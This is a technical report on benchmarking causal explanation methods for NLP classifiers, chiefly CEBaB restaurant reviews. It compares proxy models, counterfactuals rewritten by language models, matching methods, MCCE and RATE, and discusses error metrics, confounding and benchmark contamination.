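When Wu and colleagues added the human-edited texts to S-Learner's training data, its error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. They conclude that the proxies' gains probably come from training on an explicit counterfactual objective, not just from more data.

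Another possible explanation is that S-Learner might have gained little from these texts under any training objective. Its regression receives only the four concept labels, so the edited texts just give it more examples of the same 81 combinations, whereas a proxy takes the whole text as input.

Wu and colleagues also tested a baseline that averages the effects of each concept change across the human-written training pairs and uses that average as the estimate for every review. This average should be close to the true CaCE as CEBaB measures it, with no confounding. Its L2 error on BERT was still 0.80, only slightly better than ConExp's 0.82, and the two methods differed by at most 0.03 on the other three networks. ConExp's poor score on CEBaB therefore comes mostly from giving every review the same estimate, and very little of it comes from confounding.

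Another baseline changes the meaning of the cosine scores. Wu and colleagues took a random training review, ran BERT on it and subtracted the output for the original. The cosine distance was 0.53, lower than that of any of the original seven methods. The random review contains no information about the edit, but the estimate and the measured effect have a term in common:

$$z = f(s) - f(x), \qquad y = f(\tilde x) - f(x).$$

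If the model is almost certain that a review deserves one star, it will predict a higher rating for nearly any other text, whether an edit or a random review. If the three outputs are independent, each with the same mean and a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the average product $y \cdot z$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average squared length of each vector is $2\sigma^2$. The cosine and the cosine distance are therefore both about 1/2.

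Abraham and colleagues' random baseline, which scored 1.00, didn't use the model's output for the original review. If a method does subtract this output, a score of about 0.5 or 0.6 on CEBaB is no evidence that it gets the direction of an effect right for the right reason. The proxies' score of 0.35 is still a real improvement, but over a baseline of about 0.53 rather than 1.00.

### Using the proxy in place of the model

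Wu and colleagues suggest deploying a proxy instead of the model it explains, since the proxy also learns to reproduce the model's ordinary predictions. RoBERTa's hidden-state proxy, trained on human-written pairs, had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on the rating task, compared with 0.70 for RoBERTa. The proxy's explanations were also more accurate for its own behaviour (L2 error of 0.37) than for RoBERTa's (0.47).

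This would help someone who can choose which model to deploy. An auditor who has to explain a model already in use still needs the proxy to match that model, so the relevant score for the auditor is 0.47.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the slices separate the concepts. They set the food slice to "unknown" for every test review, which should remove the influence of food on the predicted rating. The correlation between food labels and predictions fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too. They also traced which words affected the prediction through each slice, using a sample sentence about a noisy restaurant with friendly waiters and delicious pasta. "Loud" stood out for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service, but "delicious" also counted, incorrectly, towards service. The slices therefore separate the concepts only partly, despite the low error on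 CEBaB.

### Asking a language model for the counterfactual

A proxy works for only one explained model, so comparing ten models requires training ten proxies. Gat and colleagues regard this as a major disadvantage. A counterfactual text doesn't depend on the model, so the same text can be used for all ten. Gat and colleagues' theorem on order-faithfulness gave them another reason to rely on approximate counterfactuals.

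Their prompts name the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed. They choose which concepts to hold fixed using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to the factors it influences. In their graph for CEBaB, an unobserved set of circumstances influences all four concepts, and the concepts influence both the text and the star rating. A prompt that changes service should hold food, ambiance and noise fixed, because the shared circumstances make them correlated with service. The graph has no arrow from noise to ambiance, so prompts about noise also hold ambiance fixed and capture only the direct effect.

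The star rating should not stay fixed, because it is a collider, meaning that several of the factors influence it. If the service improves while the rating stays at four stars, something else in the review has to get worse. An instruction to keep the rating would therefore create a false link between good service and, for instance, bad food.

Gat and colleagues tested three ways to write counterfactuals. The first gives ChatGPT only an instruction (zero-shot). The second also gives it three human edits of the relevant concept (few-shot), so it needs only 12 edits for all four concepts. The third trains T5, a much smaller language model, on the original reviews and human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set.

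### Retrieving a similar review

Writing a new text for every explanation takes time and money, so Gat and colleagues also developed a cheaper matching method. It searches existing reviews that have the new concept value for the one most similar to the original. Similarity is the cosine between the two reviews' vectors from a text encoder, so the quality of the match depends on which reviews the encoder places close together.

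An ordinary encoder may place reviews close together because they mention the same dish, even if they disagree about the ambiance. Gat and colleagues therefore trained the encoder with four kinds of text. Their illustration uses the lobster review, with a change of service from negative to positive:

| Kind of text | Example | How it relates to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Only the service has changed |
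| Match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Another review with the right labels |
| Misspecified counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | An edit of the wrong concept |
| Misspecified match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Another review with the wrong labels |

ChatGPT wrote the two kinds of edit during training. Small classifiers predicted the concept labels. The researchers used these labels to sort the existing reviews into matches and misspecified matches, and to discard ChatGPT edits that had accidentally changed another concept. The method doesn't need ChatGPT after training.

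The training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for placing a review $x$ closer to texts in a preferred set $X_+$ than to texts in another set $X_-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,x_-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, and the constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, determines how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. If each set contains one text, and the preferred text has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the similarities raises the loss to 2.13. The full objective adds six such losses, one for each pair of the four kinds of text. Together they train the encoder to rank counterfactuals closest to the original, then matches, then misspecified counterfactuals, then misspecified matches.

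A match ranks above an edit that changes the wrong concept, even though the edit shares far more words with the original. For example, the edit "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" would give no information about better service.

### Errors over five models

Gat and colleagues explained five models. DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on original reviews, while two chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were prompted to rate the reviews. The scores below are averages over the five models, the 24 concept changes and the three distances. The last column shows the error when each method averages the effects from ten texts instead of one.

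| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Few-shot ChatGPT | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Zero-shot ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

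Written counterfactuals have about half the error of retrieved ones. Among the retrieval methods, the trained encoder does best, but Approx, which only compares labels, does nearly as well.

The encoder trained to predict stars is no better than random selection when it retrieves a single review. It probably places reviews with the same rating close together, so for a four-star review with bad service it tends to find a four-star review with good service. In effect, it holds the rating, which is a collider, fixed and misses much of the change it should estimate.

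Gat and colleagues also tested removing parts of the training objective. This made little difference on the actual collection of reviews, where the full method had an average L2 error of 0.65 and no reduced version was worse than 0.67, including one trained without any ChatGPT edits. Larger differences appeared only when the researchers added edits of the wrong concept to the collection. The full method's error rose to 0.70, while a version trained without such edits reached 0.83. Most collections of reviews contain no edits, so a user could probably train the encoder more simply.

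It also needed no human labels. When ChatGPT predicted the concept labels instead, the L2 error was again 0.65.

In another test, the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection, and the trained encoder's average error fell to 0.09. They take this as a sign that matching could outperform generation if the collection contained the right texts. But when the encoder retrieves the same edit that is used for scoring, the error is automatically zero. The result shows that the encoder can usually find a counterfactual among hundreds of other reviews, but not how well matching would work with a larger collection of ordinary reviews.

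### Averaging several texts

Using ten texts instead of one improves every method in the table. Ten random reviews with the new concept value give a lower error (0.54) than one review that Approx matched on all the labels (0.58).

In the simple model used earlier for Approx, half of the expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$ came from the retrieved review. Ten matches shrink that half to a tenth, so the total is

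$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{10} = 1.1\,\sigma^2,$$

which would reduce a typical L2 error by about 26%. On BERT, Approx's L2 error fell from 0.81 to 0.68, or 16%. The smaller gain is plausible, because averaging doesn't correct wrongly predicted labels.

When a method retrieves texts in order of similarity, using more of them can increase its error, because each additional text resembles the original less. For DistilBERT, the trained encoder's error began to rise after about 20 matches, and with more than 100 it was as high as with a single match. Gat and colleagues used ten matches for all methods and say that the choice was arbitrary.

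Written counterfactuals don't become less similar in this way, but they gain less from averaging. On BERT, averaging ten rewrites reduced the L2 error from 0.42 to 0.36 for T5 and from 0.45 to 0.42 for few-shot ChatGPT. If the squared error is a fixed part plus a random part that shrinks with the number of rewrites, even unlimited rewrites would leave an error of about 0.35 for T5 and 0.42 for ChatGPT, though this is a rough extrapolation from two points. Part of the remaining error is noise in the human edits used for scoring. T5's lower limit suggests that ChatGPT's edits also differ consistently from the workers' edits.

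Averaging also affects the comparison between GPT-3 and the proxies. A proxy trained on many edits predicts roughly the average output over the wordings that workers might choose, whereas Wu and colleagues used only one GPT-3 rewrite per review. Averaging over several rewrites would probably have put GPT-3 ahead on BERT, where the two were tied.

### Speed

The trained encoder took 0.03 seconds to find a match for one review, while T5 took 0.84 seconds to write a counterfactual and few-shot ChatGPT took 2.5. For 100 reviews, the times were 0.27, 84 and 252 seconds, the basis for Gat and colleagues' claim that matching is up to 1,000 times faster.

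That ratio depends on how the methods were run. Writing 100 counterfactuals took almost exactly 100 times as long as writing one, so the rewrites apparently ran one after another, while the encoder processed all the reviews together. Parallel requests would narrow the gap. For a single review, matching was about 80 times faster than ChatGPT and 30 times faster than T5. Since the written counterfactuals had about half the error of matching, matching makes most sense for large volumes of text, or where privacy rules prevent sending the text to an outside company.

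### Methods from 2024

Later work on CEBaB addressed two problems that these methods leave open. One is that a prompt or a match can hold a concept fixed only if somebody has named it. Diners complain about prices, for example, but CEBaB has no label for them. *MCCE* (Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer, 2024) is a method for cases where some relevant concepts are unobserved. The paper scores it by ICaCE-Error on CEBaB's test set, with BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger Llama 3 as the explained models. It also describes CEBaB as the only known dataset with human-verified approximate counterfactuals, so even in late 2024 there were few other datasets for testing a new method.

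The other problem is the need for a counterfactual text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) follows Guerner and colleagues in editing the vector that represents a review rather than the review's words, then applies a linear rating classifier to the edited vector. According to the paper, the edited vectors can replace real counterfactuals in estimates of a concept's average effect on the rating. Effects on individual reviews are harder to estimate, and the paper tests them with an adapted version of Abraham and colleagues' error measure.

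### How much of the gain comes from imitating the editors

The proxies with human-written pairs and the trained T5 had thousands of examples of how CEBaB's workers change a review, so they could have improved their scores by learning the workers' habits, such as exaggeration.

In Gat and colleagues' results for written counterfactuals, imitating CEBaB's editors can explain at most a small part of T5's lead over Approx. T5 had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.58 for Approx. Zero-shot ChatGPT, which was given no human edits to learn from, had an error of 0.32, so it achieved 0.26 of T5's 0.30 improvement over Approx.

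The proxies depend more on human edits. On BERT, the input version's L2 error is 0.63 with sampled pairs and 0.45 with human-written ones, so most of the improvement from 0.74 disappears without the edits. Imitation is only one possible reason, because human-written pairs would be better training data even if no worker exaggerated. A sampled counterfactual differs from the original in many ways besides the concept, so a proxy trained on sampled pairs learns to predict the output for a typical review with the new labels. With human-written pairs, it learns how the output changes when the rest of the review stays the same.

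A stricter test could keep some workers' edits for scoring and train only on edits by others. This would remove the advantage of knowing an individual's habits, though habits that most workers share would still help. Another could train on edits of three concepts and test on the fourth. The input version can't be tested this way, because it would have no trained token for the fourth concept. For the same reason, using it on a new concept first requires pairs of texts for that concept.

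Neither test would reveal a mistake that ChatGPT and the workers share. Zero-shot ChatGPT's low error shows that it edits reviews much as people do, which is useful if human edits approximate the true counterfactuals well. CEBaB can't show whether they do, because human edits are its only reference. In LIBERTy, the references come from a known causal process, and explanation methods train on ordinary texts and the explained model's outputs for them. Toker and colleagues found part of the ranking reversed there.

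## What the restaurant reviews do not cover

CEBaB covers one task, predicting the rating of a restaurant review, and only in English. Diners wrote the original reviews in 2010. The restaurants are categorized as Italian, American, French, seafood or Mediterranean, and Italian restaurants account for 1,076 of the 2,299 reviews. In the dataset's documentation, Abraham and colleagues write that they made no effort to ensure coverage of cuisines or regions, and that the data are "highly limited" for real-world tasks.

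The reviews are also short. Abraham and colleagues limited their models' input to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the texts in LIBERTy average more than 300 words. In a longer text, a concept can come up in several places, and a rewrite has to change all of them consistently. For example, a job applicant may mention work experience in three paragraphs.

Each of the four concepts can only be positive, negative or unknown. A decent meal and the best meal of someone's life both count as positive, and slow service and horrid service both count as negative, so the benchmark can't test whether a method distinguishes degrees of quality. "Unknown" means that the diner didn't mention the concept, even though the waiter, for example, was still friendly or rude. The benchmark's average error therefore combines errors on changes in what happened with errors on changes in what the diner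 mentioned.

All four concepts in CEBaB are opinions about the meal, and better opinions go with better ratings. For all twelve combinations of concept and change, BERT's average effect has the sign anyone would guess from ranking "negative" below "unknown" and "unknown" below "positive". CEBaB has no concept that should have no effect, such as gender in a hiring model, and none whose direction of effect is hard to guess. Auditors often need explanations for concepts like these.

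### What failure and success imply

A narrow benchmark can still disprove a general claim. The claim that a method measures how any concept affects any text classifier is false if the method fails to detect that better food raises a restaurant's predicted rating. Abraham and colleagues make this argument, writing that sentiment analysis alone was enough to produce their negative results. The argument is strongest against TCAV, which also failed Goyal and colleagues' test with coloured bars.

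The argument assumes that CEBaB is an easy case for the method. It may not be an easy case for CausaLM, because the edits weaken the correlations CausaLM was built to handle. CEBaB is also harder than the template sentences researchers used before. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* points out that CEBaB is much smaller, that many of its concept labels are missing, and that no single word determines a concept's value.

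A method that fails on CEBaB can work well on other data. On CEBaB, matching with an encoder trained to predict the rating did no better than picking a random review with the new concept value. Toker and colleagues found that the same kind of matching, with an encoder trained to predict the label, had the lowest error on individual texts of all the methods they tested on LIBERTy.

On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by language models had about half the error of retrieved ones, but on LIBERTy, retrieval did better. CEBaB's results therefore support the claim that language models can imitate human edits of short reviews, but not the broader claim that one kind of method is best in general.

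### What "everything else constant" measures

CEBaB's causal graph has no arrows between concepts, so in the graph noise can't affect ambiance. In real restaurants it can, and some reviews don't separate the two. One review in the published sample reads "The ambiance is quiet, but not so quiet as to inhibit conversation." A worker who has to make this restaurant loud without changing the ambiance must rewrite the review's only sentence about ambiance.

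Suppose that an explained model gives these expected ratings to reviews that are otherwise the same (the numbers are invented):

| | Pleasant ambiance | Unpleasant ambiance |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4.2 stars | 3.1 stars |
| Loud | 3.9 stars | 3.0 stars |

Suppose ten diners each have a quiet evening in a pleasant room and give the restaurant 4.2 stars. With loud music, five of them would still have found the room pleasant and five wouldn't. When workers edit only the noise in the reviews, every rating falls to 3.9, so the measured effect is −0.3 stars. If the diners could repeat the evening with the music on, ratings would fall by 0.3 for those who still found the room pleasant and by 1.2 for the others. The average total effect is −0.75 stars, and the edits capture less than half of it.

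Let $f(n, a)$ be the model's output for noise level $n$ and ambiance $a$. If loud music changes the ambiance from $a$ to $a'$, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$f(\text{loud}, a') - f(\text{quiet}, a) = \underbrace{f(\text{loud}, a) - f(\text{quiet}, a)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{f(\text{loud}, a') - f(\text{loud}, a)}_{\text{through ambiance}}.$$

For a diner whose evening would be spoiled by the music, the total effect is −1.2 stars, made up of a direct effect of −0.3 and an effect of −0.9 through ambiance. The edits capture only the direct effect. A method that correctly estimated the average total effect of −0.75 stars would therefore be wrong by 0.45 stars on every edit pair, while a method that ignored the effect on ambiance would score perfectly.

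Like the instruction, the definition of an edit pair helps keep out edits that change more than one concept. If a worker makes the room loud and also spoils the ambiance, and the labels show both changes, the two texts don't form a pair for noise. CEBaB therefore leaves out many edits that would have shown an effect of noise through ambiance.

Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how strongly the model reacts to complaints about noise needs the direct effect, but a restaurant owner who wants to know how turning the music down would change the predicted ratings needs the total effect. In LIBERTy's data on job applications, Toker and colleagues let gender affect the hiring label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. A model that learned this pattern perfectly could ignore words that reveal gender, so editing only those words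 would not change its prediction. Changing an applicant's gender in the causal model would still change the prediction, because it would also change the education and experience in the text.

The average direct effect also depends on which texts are included. In the invented table, loud music lowers the rating by 0.3 stars in a pleasant room but by 0.1 in an unpleasant one. The average is −0.3 if all the original reviews describe pleasant rooms and −0.2 if half do. An average measured on CEBaB may therefore be wrong for another collection of reviews, even if the model is the same and every edit is perfect.

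*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect of one property of a text, such as humour, by giving the rest of the text the same distribution whether or not the humour is present. The researcher has to choose that distribution, and the effect depends on the choice. The paper contrasts this with the natural effect, which also includes the effect of the language that usually accompanies humour, such as optimism.

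If diners who complain about noise also tend to complain about parking, the natural effect of noise includes the parking complaints. The total effect excludes them because noise doesn't cause parking problems.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

CEBaB has no label for prices, but it can measure the effect of service without one, because workers who edit the service in a review are supposed to leave the prices alone. Missing labels are a bigger problem for methods that learn from the labels. If expensive restaurants have better service and prices are unlabelled, such a method may attribute the effect of high prices to good service.

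In *MCCE*, Jifan Gao and Guanhua Chen try to fill the gap with information from inside the explained model. Let $C$ be a table of the known concept labels for $n$ texts, and let $H$ contain the model's last hidden vector for each text. MCCE removes from $H$ everything that a linear regression on the labels can predict. It calls what remains pseudo-concepts:

$$C_{\text{pseudo}} = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

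It then fits the explained model's output as a linear combination of both, $f(X) \approx C\beta + C_{\text{pseudo}}\gamma$. To estimate the effect of friendlier service, it changes the service label, computes the fitted output and subtracts the explained model's actual output for the original review.

Gao and Chen tested this by hiding labels that CEBaB does have. They hid each of the four concepts in turn and then each of the six possible pairs, and averaged the errors. These are the results for BERT:

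| | L2: one hidden | Two hidden | Cosine: one hidden | Two hidden | Norms: one hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Hiding a second concept raises S-Learner's L2 error by 0.19 but MCCE's by 0.03. MCCE beats S-Learner throughout, but it clearly beats the proxy only on cosine distance when two concepts are hidden. Matching the proxy is still an achievement, because MCCE's training objective doesn't use the human-written edit pairs that the proxy learns from.

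Gao and Chen report no run with all four labels, so their results don't show how much hiding the first concept increases the error. Their errors are also on a different scale from those in earlier work, where Approx had an L2 error of 0.81 on BERT. Two sets of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart, so if the errors were measured on probabilities, an error of 1.52 would be larger than any possible error from predicting no effect. Gao and Chen's derivation uses the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and they may have used those scores here too. With one concept hidden, the three baselines have the same cosine distances for Llama 3 as for RoBERTa, which looks like a copying error.

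They attribute MCCE's lead over S-Learner to a smaller bias from the hidden concepts. Their own equations suggest another reason. The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the labels by construction ($C^{\top}C_{\text{pseudo}} = 0$), so they drop out of the least-squares equation for the labelled concepts:

$$C^{\top}C\,\beta = C^{\top}f(X).$$

The coefficients $\beta$ and their bias are therefore the same as in a linear regression without pseudo-concepts. In the invented table of 200 reviews from the beginning of this report, good service raises the rating by 0.5 stars, but a regression without the food labels gives 1.7. A perfect pseudo-concept would contain the part of food quality that service can't predict. Adding it would make the regression fit every review exactly, but the coefficient for service would still be 1.7.

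MCCE can still have a lower error, because a better fit to the original review makes the estimate less noisy. Take the 100 invented reviews with bad service. Without food labels, a regression predicts 4.1 stars for any review with good service. Gao and Chen's version of S-Learner subtracts the model's actual output from that prediction, so it estimates an effect of 0.1 stars for the 20 reviews with good food and 2.1 for the 80 with bad food. MCCE with the perfect pseudo-concept estimates 1.7 for all of them. Both methods overestimate the effect by 1.2 stars on average, but the average error is 1.36 stars for S-Learner and 1.20 for MCCE.

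The experiment on CEBaB can't easily separate the two explanations, because the workers' edits probably leave little correlation between the concepts and therefore little bias to remove. Unedited reviews would be a harder test, but they would lack the counterfactuals needed for scoring.

### The search for a second human-written benchmark

Nobody appears to have released another set of human-written counterfactuals for measuring concept effects, in any language, domain or medium, since CEBaB in 2022. In 2023, Gat and colleagues called CEBaB the only established benchmark for causal explanation methods. Gao and Chen knew of no alternative in late 2024, and Toker and colleagues discussed no other human-written benchmark in 2026.

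Several datasets have some of what such a benchmark needs. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses CEBaB alongside collections of hotel and beer reviews. The hotel reviews have labels for seven concepts, including cleanliness, location and value for money. Labels are enough to run ConExp or Approx, but without edited versions of the reviews, there are no measured effects to compare the methods' estimates with. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* introduces EEEC+, which extends Feder and colleagues' template sentences to three races and five moods. EEEC+ has counterfactuals, but its sentences are synthetic.

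The labour involved probably explains the gap. If five workers checked all four concepts in each of the eight possible edits, each original review would need 160 judgements. Eight concepts would mean 16 edits and 640 judgements, so doubling the number of concepts quadruples the checking.

Good editors are also hard to find. For *CORE* (2022), a paper on generating counterfactual training data, people edited sentence pairs from a logical-inference dataset with the help of retrieved examples. Mechanical Turk workers who hadn't passed a qualification test did poor work, so the researchers recruited computer science graduate students instead. CEBaB's team could rely on workers it already knew, but a team working in another language would need to find and test new ones, and editing medical notes would require medical training.

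Total effects would be even harder to get from human editors. A worker would have to decide whether loud music would have spoiled the diner's evening, and could seldom tell from the original review. The measured effect would then depend on the workers' beliefs about restaurants as well as on the model.

### Test texts in the training data

CEBaB's original and edited reviews are public on GitHub and Hugging Face. A language model trained on them could reproduce a worker's edit from memory. Its error would then be close to zero, but would not measure how well the model edits new reviews.

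There is no documented case of CEBaB entering a model's training data, but there are such cases for other benchmarks. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) recounts that a bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. It also cites OpenAI's statement that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered the training data of a later model. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) cites a comparison of the GLUE language benchmarks with C4, a large collection of web text. The share of examples that appeared word for word in C4 ranged from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the benchmark. The report adds that contamination is extremely difficult to detect when a company keeps its training data private, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

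*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, distinguishes test inputs that appear alone in the training data from those that appear with their answers. For a model that writes counterfactuals, the input is the original review and the answer is the worker's edit. Diners posted the originals in 2010, so even an older model may have been trained on some of them. The edits date from 2022, so they can't be in C4, which was used to train T5. T5's low error on CEBaB therefore can't come from memorising the test edits during that training.

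CEBaB's 176 double edits offer a partial test of whether ChatGPT and later models have memorised the published edits. Two workers who edit the same review with the same goal will sometimes write the same sentence, especially if there is an obvious change to make, such as "rude" to "friendly". If a language model reproduces the published edits much more often than the workers reproduce each other's, memorisation is a likely reason.

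## 2023 to 2025: judging counterfactuals written by language models

On CEBaB, a language model's rewrite was an estimate, judged against a human edit as the reference. From 2023, researchers also used language models to write the references. A mistake in a reference matters more than one in an estimate, because it distorts the scores of all the methods being tested instead of lowering the score of one.

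The main attraction of counterfactuals written by language models is their low price. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. CEBaB's workers earned about 200 times as much per edit, not counting the cost of checking their work. A language model can also edit medical questions without the training that a human editor would need.

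### How a rewrite goes wrong

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) gives examples of automatic edits to laptop reviews that don't cleanly change the concept. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" leaves the compliment "smooth" beside the complaint. Replacing "easy to use" with "a bad laptop" makes the review more negative but removes the opinion about ease of use.

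Other edits include unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. When they asked it to make a review start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which also changed the relationship described in the review.

A rewrite can also sound unnatural, especially if the original has no clear value for the concept. One chatbot response in their data contained a neutral question about folding clothes. After GPT-4o rewrote the response to be positive and then rewrote that version to be negative, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square."

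Checking each rewrite helps only partly. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that grade texts, treats the change in a model's output as the sum of the intended effect, accidental changes to the quality being graded, other unintended changes, and noise. It warns that a rewrite can pass its checks and still contain unintended changes.

### A benchmark written by GPT-4

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write a second benchmark because they had no other on which to test their conclusions. They started from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, which people had labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral. The explained model predicts this stance. The concepts are the tweet's subject and the writer's age (teenage or elderly), gender and job (farmer or professor).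 Age, gender and job can also be unknown.

The researchers divided the tweets into 1,000 for training, 2,250 for matching, 250 for development and 500 for testing, with equal shares for the five subjects. They left 30% of the tweets unchanged, with the writer unknown. For each of the rest, they drew values for two of the three writer concepts, and GPT-4 rewrote the tweet in the voice of a writer who fit those values. They made some combinations of writer and stance more likely than others so that a model could learn to associate them. GPT-4 then wrote six counterfactuals for each test tweet, or 3,000 in all.

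None of these steps includes a check by people, whereas five workers judged each concept label in CEBaB. The published example suggests that a check would have been useful. GPT-4 rewrote one tweet in the voice of a teenage girl, beginning "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When it then made the writer a farmer, the tweet began with "Gosh" and mentioned being "out in the fields". This edit changed the job but also removed some of the teenage voice. The reference effect of being a farmer also depends on how GPT-4 portrays farmers' writing.

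Gat and colleagues explained two models. One was trained on new stance labels from GPT-4, which labeled 64.8% of the tweets "neutral", compared with 25.5% in the original labels. The new labels weakened the planted association between the writer's identity and stance, so identity had little effect on that model. The other model was trained on the original labels and picked up the association. CEBaB includes no concept like the writer's gender, which auditors may want a model to ignore.

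The test also made retrieval harder. For a tweet about abortion, for example, the matching methods could choose only from tweets about the other four subjects. These are the errors with one text per estimate, averaged over the two models and the three distances, beside the corresponding averages over five models on CEBaB:

| Method | CEBaB | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.41 |
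| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Matching with an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The ranking is almost the same. Only Approx and the ordinary encoder, which were nearly tied on CEBaB, change places. Averaging ten texts again improved every method. (The published overall average for Approx is 0.66, but the scores it combines average 0.62.)

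This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and may imitate a teenager or a farmer in similar ways. Gat and colleagues note that the references are also model-written. The ban on tweets about the same subject also puts retrieval, but not rewriting, at a disadvantage. The comparison among the retrieval methods is more informative, since they all choose from the same tweets. In that comparison, the trained encoder's lead over random choice was 0.08, down from 0.14 on CEBaB.

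ChatGPT's advantage is also mostly in estimating the size of effects. On the model trained with GPT-4's labels, its error in size (difference of norms) was 0.16, compared with 0.45 for random choice, but its error in direction (cosine distance) was 0.74, compared with 0.85. Even the best method was therefore poor at estimating the direction of these small effects.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues look for a way to use flawed rewrites. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to produce better ones. They ask a question of the same form as in CEBaB: how much would the score change if the response were more positive, or longer, but otherwise the same? They estimate the average effect over many responses.

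One of their tests uses film reviews and checks whether starting with a vowel affects the score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel. One of these begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model scored it at −7.6. When asked to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o deleted "It was" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The original's score minus the rewrite's is −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points.

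GPT-4o then rewrote its own rewrite to start with a vowel. This restored "It was" but not the typos, and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero, because both went through GPT-4o and neither has the typos.

To see why this works in general, suppose that a text's score is the sum of two parts. The part $g(w)$ depends on whether the text has the attribute ($w=1$) or not ($w=0$), and on features that rewriting never alters, such as the film under review. The part $h$ depends on features that rewriting may alter, such as typos. If the original has the attribute, the three scores are

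$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & g(1) + h_{\text{original}}\\
\text{rewrite:}\quad & g(0) + h_{\text{first}}\\
\text{rewrite of the rewrite:}\quad & g(1) + h_{\text{second}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The true effect is $g(1)-g(0)$. The original minus the first rewrite equals this effect plus $h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{first}}$, which includes the value of every correction GPT-4o made. The second rewrite minus the first equals the effect plus $h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{first}}$. This added term averages to zero if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of changes in both directions.

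Let $R$ be the reward model and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of the response $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. The estimate for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,}\\[2pt] R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

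and RATE averages these values. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute, so that a typo costs as much in a positive review as in a negative one. The first assumption is easier to satisfy than the one in Gat and colleagues' theorem on order-faithfulness, which requires the errors to average to zero. RATE allows a consistent error if it is equal in both directions.

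The same algebra gives the bias of an average based on single rewrites. If half the texts have the attribute, the corrections count with opposite signs in the two halves, and the remaining bias is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0\big),$$

where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the averages of $h$ over the originals with and without the attribute. If typos are equally common in both groups, the average is right even though the individual pairs are wrong. If only the reviews that start with a vowel have typos, and these cost two points each time, the average is wrong by one point. Simply comparing the two groups' average scores would be wrong by two.

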